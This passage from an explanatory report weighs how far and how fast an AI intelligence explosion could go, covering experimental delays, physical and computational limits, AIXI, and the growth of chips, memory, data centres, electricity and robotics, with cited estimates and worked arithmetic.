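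He thinks these limits matter most at first, and that over time a very capable AI would find ways around many of them, for instance by developing experiments on cells that replace slower ones on animals. He predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. One reason he gives is that a few very skilled researchers make a large share of the major discoveries. Another is that some discoveries come long after they become possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes.

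The main reply, as with experiment compute, is that better researchers need fewer experiments. Suppose a disease has one of 1,024 possible causes, and each experiment takes a month. Testing the causes one at a time would take about 43 years on average. If each experiment ruled out half of the remaining causes, ten experiments would find the cause in ten months. A laboratory with enough equipment could instead test all 1,024 causes at once and finish in a month. Better planning can't shorten that month; the AI would have to invent a faster kind of experiment or an accurate simulation.

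In Zenil's small experiments, a system that chose questions based on which explanations were still possible also found the underlying rule in fewer rounds than one that asked at random. The reduction from 43 years to ten months is an idealised case, because real diseases rarely divide neatly into a list of causes.

Amodei's tenfold speed-up is demanding by this measure. Suppose a project normally takes ten years, seven of them spent waiting for experiments. If thinking took no time, the project would still take seven years, a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. If better design also removed half of the waiting, it would take three and a half years. To finish in one year, the AI would have to avoid six-sevenths of the waiting, by skipping experiments, speeding them up or running them side by side.

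Slow feedback, like long training runs, limits how many rounds of experiments can be run one after another. In three years, a million copies of an AI could complete three million one-year projects, but only in three successive rounds. People also change their behaviour in response to experiments on markets and societies, so an old result may no longer apply.

Most of these delays barely slow the software loop, because AI research happens mainly on computers. They matter more for how broad the resulting superintelligence would be. Human experts have to wait for the same experiments, so slow feedback doesn't stop AI from overtaking them. But for the first few years, it could keep AI's lead in medicine or politics much smaller than its lead in mathematics.

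### Limits that apply to any mind

Some limits would remain even if AI had perfect software and all the time it wanted. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds.

| Kind of limit | Why it constrains any mind |
|---|---|
| Physics | Nothing travels faster than light, computation uses energy, and a finite space can hold only a finite amount of information |
| Real time | Weather, living things and societies run at their own speed, and nobody can simulate them precisely enough to skip the wait |
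| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and making the others takes time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance | Measurements are incomplete and have finite precision, which limits prediction and control |
| Complexity | The work needed to solve some problems exactly grows extremely fast with their size |
| Logic | No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop, and some true statements have no proof within a given system |

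Weather forecasting shows how missing measurements limit prediction. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, making the starting measurements 1,000 times more precise keeps the forecast useful for about 20 more days, because the errors take about ten doublings to grow back to their old size (2¹⁰ is 1,024). A million-fold improvement would add only about 40 days. An AI could write a better forecasting program, but it couldn't deduce measurements that nobody had taken.

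The limit from complexity has similar arithmetic. Suppose a problem consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, and the only way to solve it is to try every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, a computer that could handle 60 choices could handle only about 80 with a million times more compute. On this kind of problem, even Greenblatt's million-fold gain in the first year would achieve very little.

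### Why these limits rarely stop AI near the human level

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence concludes from arithmetic like this that errors accumulate as we look further ahead, and that reducing them takes exponentially more computation. He argues that this limits how intelligent any system can usefully be.

Sotala accepts that the limits exist but replies that this doesn't show people are close to them. A limit on weather forecasting applies equally to people and machines, but it wouldn't stop machines from doing much better than people in every other field, or even in weather forecasting if present methods were poor.

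His best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments. In the Good Judgment Project, volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The best of them, known as superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other volunteers were about events 100 days away. They also beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, so they must have made better use of the information available to everyone. If some people can see three times as far ahead as others using the same information, ordinary human judgement isn't close to the limit.

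Other events seem impossible for anyone to forecast. In a long-running study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who studied expert judgement, thought the task itself was the problem. They imagined a twentieth century in which the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. History would surely have gone differently, but nobody could have predicted how.

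An AI doesn't always need a long-range forecast to succeed. Kahneman and Klein class poker and warfare as highly uncertain fields in which skill still matters, because the best moves reliably raise the chance of winning. An AI that could react to events faster than its rivals would also need to predict them less.

Limits from complexity are often even looser in practice, because they apply to the hardest cases or to perfect answers. Genewein and colleagues point out that playing chess perfectly would require a search too large for any computer. Even a superintelligence wouldn't play provably perfect chess, but today's programs beat every human player with good approximations. Software for checking chip designs routinely solves problems with many thousands of yes-or-no choices, far more than the 80 in the example above. Real designs have patterns that let the software rule out most combinations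 without trying them.

It would be more useful to know which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Genewein and colleagues say that theory helps much less here, and that often the only way to learn how good an approximation can get is to find one and run it. So although the table of limits rules out an all-powerful AI, it doesn't show how powerful an AI could be, or whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

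Sotala concludes that AI could substantially surpass human intelligence and perhaps master fields that are now too hard for people. He also finds no meaningful lower bound on how long this would take, and considers it plausible that an AI could become a major or even dominant actor within days or weeks. His claim about speed is weaker, because the lack of a known minimum isn't evidence that the process will be fast. Present methods have practical minimums, including the months needed to train a leading model and the duration of any experiments it depends on.

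### AIXI, the theoretical optimum

If we ignore all limits on computation, we can mathematically describe a best possible agent, called AIXI. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, developed the theory.

AIXI starts with every world that a computer program could simulate. It gives more weight to simpler worlds, halving the weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that produces them. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the worlds that made that observation most likely. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all the weighted worlds.

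The Legg–Hutter score, named after Hutter and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, uses the same weights to measure intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is a world, *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that world, and *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that world. The sum covers every computable world. A world with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score.

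Even with unlimited time to think, AIXI has to learn about its world through observation and experiment. Suppose the world produces a fixed sequence of yes-or-no observations, and the shortest program that generates it is 1,000 bits long. AIXI predicts each observation by something like a weighted vote among all the programs that have been right so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The 1,000-bit program is never wrong and keeps its weight of 2^(−1000), so the vote can be wrong at most 1,000 times. That is few mistakes for an agent that starts with no knowledge of which world it is in, but a more complicated world allows more.

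No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the required weights exactly. Researchers have written programs that approximate it and improve with more compute, but the simplest ones need enormous increases in compute for steady gains in ability. A neural network designed for particular tasks may do much better on them with the same resources.

The Legg–Hutter score is also a poor guide to usefulness in our own world, because it averages over every computable world. It also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can matter a great deal for short programs, which have the most weight.

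So AIXI proves that there is a highest score, but it doesn't establish how close an AI could get to that score with 10²⁸ FLOP, or how much closer after three more years. A theory of the best agent that a given set of chips could run would be much more informative about the near-term limit. Researchers have developed restricted versions of AIXI that are computable, but these are still impractical.

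## New chips, factories and electricity

Hardware could eventually improve by about as many orders of magnitude as software, and by many more if civilisation captured all the energy the sun gives off. Most of that improvement is out of reach within a few years, because the necessary factories and power stations take too long to build. The near-term limit depends on how many chips companies can install in about three years.

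### How far hardware could go eventually

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much chips could improve, measured by the number of operations they can do per joule of energy. They put the current figure at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Using an estimate from Epoch AI, they think the present way of making chips allows roughly another 200-fold improvement, a little over 2 OOMs.

To go further, chip makers would need a different technology. The usual limit for any such technology comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information always gives off at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

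Ordinary computers constantly erase bits. When a chip multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps an 8-bit answer, it erases 8 bits, and the original numbers can't be recovered from the answer alone. Davidson and colleagues add a little for intermediate steps and round up to 10 erasures per operation. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 3 million times (6.5 OOMs) better than today.

Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that gets close to this efficiency. The brain is a useful precedent for better software, but not for hardware this efficient. If it does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only five times as many as current chips.

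There may also be a way round Landauer's limit. A reversible computer would keep enough information at every step to run the calculation backwards, so it would erase nothing and the limit wouldn't apply. For example, a circuit could replace two bits, *A* and *B*, with *A* and a bit that shows whether they differ, which is enough to recover *B*. Such a computer would have to store its intermediate results or carefully undo them, and it would need to run slowly to save much energy. Davidson and colleagues mention reversible computing but leave it out of their totals.

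They estimate how far the number of chips could grow from how much electricity AI could use. In early 2025 they put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1–0.3% and thought it could rise 100-fold, to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would allow a 300,000-fold increase, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), which they round down to 5. Solar power in space could add another 9 OOMs if it captured everything the sun emits.

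| Source of growth | Room left (OOMs) | Running total (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 13 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 19 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 24 |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | 9 | 33 |

The totals are at least as uncertain as the software estimate in the first row. A month later, Forethought published totals one OOM lower because it had reduced that estimate to 12 OOMs, and Davidson and Houlden's midpoint of 11 would lower them by one more. Forethought also converts the OOMs into jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If capability keeps growing with effective compute as it has recently, software has room for about four such jumps, chip technology for two more, and chip production for another two to five.

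None of these ceilings would be reached soon. If chips became 1.5 times as energy-efficient each year, they would take 13 years to improve 200-fold and 37 years to reach Landauer's limit. A 3,000-fold increase in energy would take almost 12 years even if the supply doubled every year. The world now uses roughly 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

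### What three years of growth would add

Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment grows 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold. At those rates, the computing power that companies buy grows 3.75-fold a year, or about 50-fold (1.7 orders of magnitude) over three years.

The latest data suggest slower growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was about sixfold in 2023. The 2.5-fold rate already includes improvements in the chips, so three years at that rate would give 16-fold growth, or 1.2 OOMs. Epoch AI sees weak signs that growth is still slowing, though these may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

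Epoch AI also estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 implies that spending on chips has recently grown about 1.7-fold a year, well below the 2.5-fold growth in the first calculation.

Spending could hardly grow 2.5-fold a year for much longer. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, and they expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year. If their annual spending grew 2.5-fold a year from there, the four companies would spend more than $11 trillion in 2029, around a tenth of the world's economic output.

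They are already struggling to pay for it from their own earnings. Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in that quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), and Google's parent company plans to issue $85 billion in shares. The four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing their results. *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027* (Yang and Li, 2026) reports that Bank of America still expected capital spending by the largest cloud companies to rise 35%, from about $851 billion in 2026 to $1.15 trillion in 2027.

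The table compares these rates, assuming for the last row that spending keeps growing by 35% a year and that chips get the same share of it.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth in three years | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grows 2.5-fold, chips improve 1.5-fold | 3.75-fold | 53-fold | 1.7 |
| Chip sales grow as they have since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 16-fold | 1.2 |
| Spending grows 35%, chips improve 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 8-fold | 0.9 |

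These figures are for yearly purchases. Companies keep their old chips when they buy new ones, so the total stock would grow even if purchases stopped growing. After years of 2.5-fold growth, all the AI chips in existence equal only about 13 months of sales at the current rate. Three more years of sales at that rate would nearly quadruple the stock (0.6 OOMs), if no chips wore out.

A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of chips if the company takes a larger share of them. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would be 125-fold in three years. If total chip sales grew only 16-fold in that time, a company keeping up that pace would need about eight times its present share, which is possible if that share is small. Leading AI companies used less than half of the world's AI compute in May 2026, according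 to a newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But a company that already has a fifth of all chips can gain at most fivefold this way, and only once.

Running AI researchers depends on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic, so counting operations may understate how much new chips would help. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Three years at the faster rate would allow almost 100 times as many copies of the same AI, or 2 OOMs. Training a better model would benefit less, because it depends more on arithmetic.

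The largest data centres have grown faster than the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for electrical power every ten months. In three years, these trends would multiply computing power at the largest site by about 35 and its electricity use by 12. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach about 6 million by January 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by then, so Hyperion alone wouldn't keep the trend going.

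An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the power needs and hardware costs of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. On that trend, the largest one in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and use 9 gigawatts, roughly as much as nine million American homes.

### Where the time goes

Most of the chips installed during a three-year window will come from factories that already exist, or are nearly finished, when it begins. Spending more can quickly change who gets those chips, but increasing the number the industry can make takes much longer.

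A new chip design is the fastest improvement to make. Factories can often start printing it immediately, according to Forethought, but producing a large stock still takes many months.

Better manufacturing takes longer. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography. After ASML develops a better machine, it has to build copies, and chip makers have to install them in their factories before they can make better chips. A new fabrication plant takes years to build and needs the same scarce machines.

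Memory is also in short supply. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory beside them, and by May 2026 memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of SK Hynix, a leading producer of this memory, told Yang and Li in July 2026 that 2027 would bring the worst shortage in the industry's history, and that he expected demand to exceed the company's capacity even beyond 2030. In March, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group had blamed the shortage on a lack of capacity to make wafers, the discs of silicon that become chips. Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns* (2026) reports his estimate that extra capacity takes at least four to five years to secure, and that supply will fall more than 20% short through 2030.

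SK Hynix benefits if investors expect a long shortage, and Kwak gave his forecast on the day the company's shares began trading in New York. The Swiss bank UBS was less definite and expected a shortage until at least the second quarter of 2028. Still, a shortage of several years is plausible because adding capacity takes a long time.

A 20% shortfall in memory leaves a company only 0.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below what it wanted. The slow growth of supply matters more. South Korea plans to double its memory production capacity within five years, which is about 15% a year, or 1.5-fold in three years. If the rest of the world does the same and AI now uses a third of all memory, AI's supply would grow only 4.5-fold in three years, even if phones and other computers got none. To sustain 16-fold growth in computing power, the industry would have to fit much more memory on each wafer or design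 AI chips that need less memory per operation.

New chips also need data centres, and a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI measures this from the start of construction, using satellite images, permits and company disclosures, so the figure excludes earlier time spent finding land and arranging power. Connecting a site to the electricity grid can add delay, since the local network may need new lines or power stations before it can supply a gigawatt. An existing site can sometimes expand faster. Colossus 1, for example, grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips to 200,000 in less than six months.

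Many of these steps can happen at the same time, so the delays don't simply add up. But the whole system can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part. A data centre finished early is no use without chips, and a chip factory that opens early can't sell processors if there is no memory to go with them.

### How far AI could shorten the delays

AI can help most with chip design, since that is done on computers. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that has already improved circuits in production chips. A company that had fully automated AI research would have plenty of AI workers that could learn chip design, but other firms have the best knowledge of manufacturing.

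If AI made chip research ten times faster, three years would bring 30 years' worth of research. At the usual improvement of 1.5-fold a year, chips would become almost 200,000 times better, a gain of more than 5 OOMs. At least half of those OOMs would require a technology that nobody has yet put into production. Factories also have to adopt each improvement in manufacturing. If they could adopt a new process once a year, and each process were twice as good as the last, chips would gain only 0.9 OOMs in three years, though that is still more than the 0.5 OOMs they would gain at their usual pace.

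AI could also plan factories better, find faults sooner and schedule deliveries of parts. This would help most where people cause the delay, and less where a factory is waiting for a machine whose maker is waiting for parts from another supplier. Forethought points out that automating the last stage of building a chip factory would bring results sooner than automating the whole process of making "the machines that make the machines" that go into it.

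More revenue would also help, because companies could afford to spend far more on chips if AI could do most office work. But this might not increase supply quickly. In the memory industry, SK Hynix doubled its operating profit in 2025 and its shares rose more than sevenfold in a year, yet the industry still expects to be short of capacity for years. Part of the reason is that memory makers are cautious, because they have built too many factories before and lost money when prices fell. AI couldn't remove that risk completely, but governments or AI companies could pay for factories in advance.

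Starting early would save the most time. A factory that takes four years to build can't produce anything within a three-year window unless construction begins more than a year before the window opens. If companies expect an intelligence explosion and order factories ahead of time, more hardware will be available when it starts. If full automation surprises them, they will have to rely on the factories they ordered for ordinary growth.

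### Whether robots could speed up industry

The case for much faster growth assumes that AI will also do physical work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, since it would already have to understand space and react in real time. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so the machines can do skilled work if something competent controls them. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a worker costing $30 an hour would also pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

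Today's economy can't grow very fast by building more factories, because there would be nobody to work in them. About four-fifths of what it produces goes to consumption, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could also build its own workers could put almost all of its output into growth.

Binder estimates how long a fully automated economy would take to produce a second copy of itself, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. A steel mill, for instance, needs electricity, ore and machinery, and the industries that supply them need steel. He estimates that the copy would take roughly a year, or well under two years including construction time. If the economy put only half its output into growth, it would double every 20 months. These figures assume no new technology, so better robots or production methods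 could speed up growth.

Biology suggests that production could eventually grow much faster. Forethought gives the example of fruit flies, whose population, and therefore number of brains, can double in days. But a fruit fly's brain can't run whatever program someone chooses, and nobody knows whether machines could make general-purpose chips that fast.

Even in Binder's account, growth would be fairly slow for the first few years, because the world has very few robots that can work without supervision and the machine tools needed to make more are scarce. He expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. At the initial rate, it would grow about 1.7-fold in three years, or 0.2 OOMs.

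AI could still get much more than 1.7 times as much electricity by taking a larger share of the supply. The same is true of machines, materials and construction workers, since chipmaking is a small part of the economy. AI chip sales have already grown many times faster than the economy by drawing in resources from elsewhere. This kind of growth could be limited because chip factories need specialised machines and very pure materials that other industries don't have to spare.

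Binder's tables can't rule out such a shortage, because they show only average purchases across each industry and not whether a factory is waiting for one particular machine. He does find that making robots and chips ten times more expensive would barely slow an automated economy, but that finding doesn't cover the effect of being unable to get a machine for two years.

Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that nobody can speed up physical manufacturing arbitrarily, and that this will dampen the feedback from better AI to better chips. They also list energy, suitable sites and rare earths among the resources whose supply might not grow fast enough, though they leave open whether this would stop progress or only slow it.

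Binder also argues that if AI couldn't automate one task in 20, people could leave the other 19 and concentrate on that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That depends on people retraining and moving quickly, which matters more over three years than over twenty. If one country banned the robots, he expects another to allow them because the profits would be so large. This is a reason to expect expansion eventually, but a few years of political resistance could easily delay it past the near term.

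Robots probably matter little to how far an intelligence explosion could go in the near term, unless they already work well when AI research becomes fully automatic. An AI could replace every researcher at an AI company and still be unable to control a robot well enough to repair a pump, in which case capable robots would come later.

### Resuming through hardware

An intelligence explosion that stalls because software has run out of easy improvements could restart when more chips become available. In the scenario Forethought calls "bumpy", software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. Later, AI that designs better chips or builds more of them starts a second acceleration. This one begins slowly because hardware takes time to make, but it could eventually become extremely fast because hardware has so much room to grow.

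Forethought considers two other paths fairly plausible. In one, software and chip research are never enough on their own, and progress speeds up only gradually as AI takes over the whole production chain. In the other, software improves by 6 orders of magnitude or more, and the resulting AI quickly shortens the delays in making hardware, so progress never noticeably slows.

In Davidson and Houlden's median case, described earlier, software gains between 4 and 5 OOMs in the first year but only about 0.2 OOMs in the fifth. Chip purchases at their present rate of growth add 0.4 OOMs every year. Hardware would therefore contribute less than a tenth as much as software in the first year, overtake it as the main source of progress around the end of the third, and contribute about twice as much in the fifth.

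New chips would also make software research faster. A company with 16 times as many chips could run 16 times as many AI researchers and give them 16 times as much compute for experiments. Because both inputs grow 16-fold, so does total research input, even if labour is a poor substitute for experiments. Some effort is wasted when researchers work in parallel, and using Davidson and Houlden's median value for that waste, research would go about five times faster, since 16^0.6 is 5.3. Software progress that had slowed to 1.5 doublings a year could then speed up to nearly 8, at least until further improvements became harder to find.

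The feedback from better chips may be stronger than the feedback from better software. Forethought gives these rough probabilities that progress would accelerate after AI took over the work, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation:

| What AI automates | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software research | About 50% |
| Software and chip research | About 75% |
| Software research, chip research and chip production | About 90% |

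One reason is that research on chips has had high returns in the past. Another is that, given enough materials, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. These are judgements rather than measurements, and the high figure for production could be right even if the acceleration took decades to become noticeable.

The second explosion would also depend on many more organisations. A company with enough chips could carry out a software explosion by itself, but better chips would require the cooperation of manufacturers and their suppliers in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If the main need were more factories and power stations, Forethought thinks China and the Gulf states could have an advantage, because they can build quickly and face fewer regulatory obstacles. A dispute between any of these countries could leave an AI company unable to get its chip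 designs manufactured.
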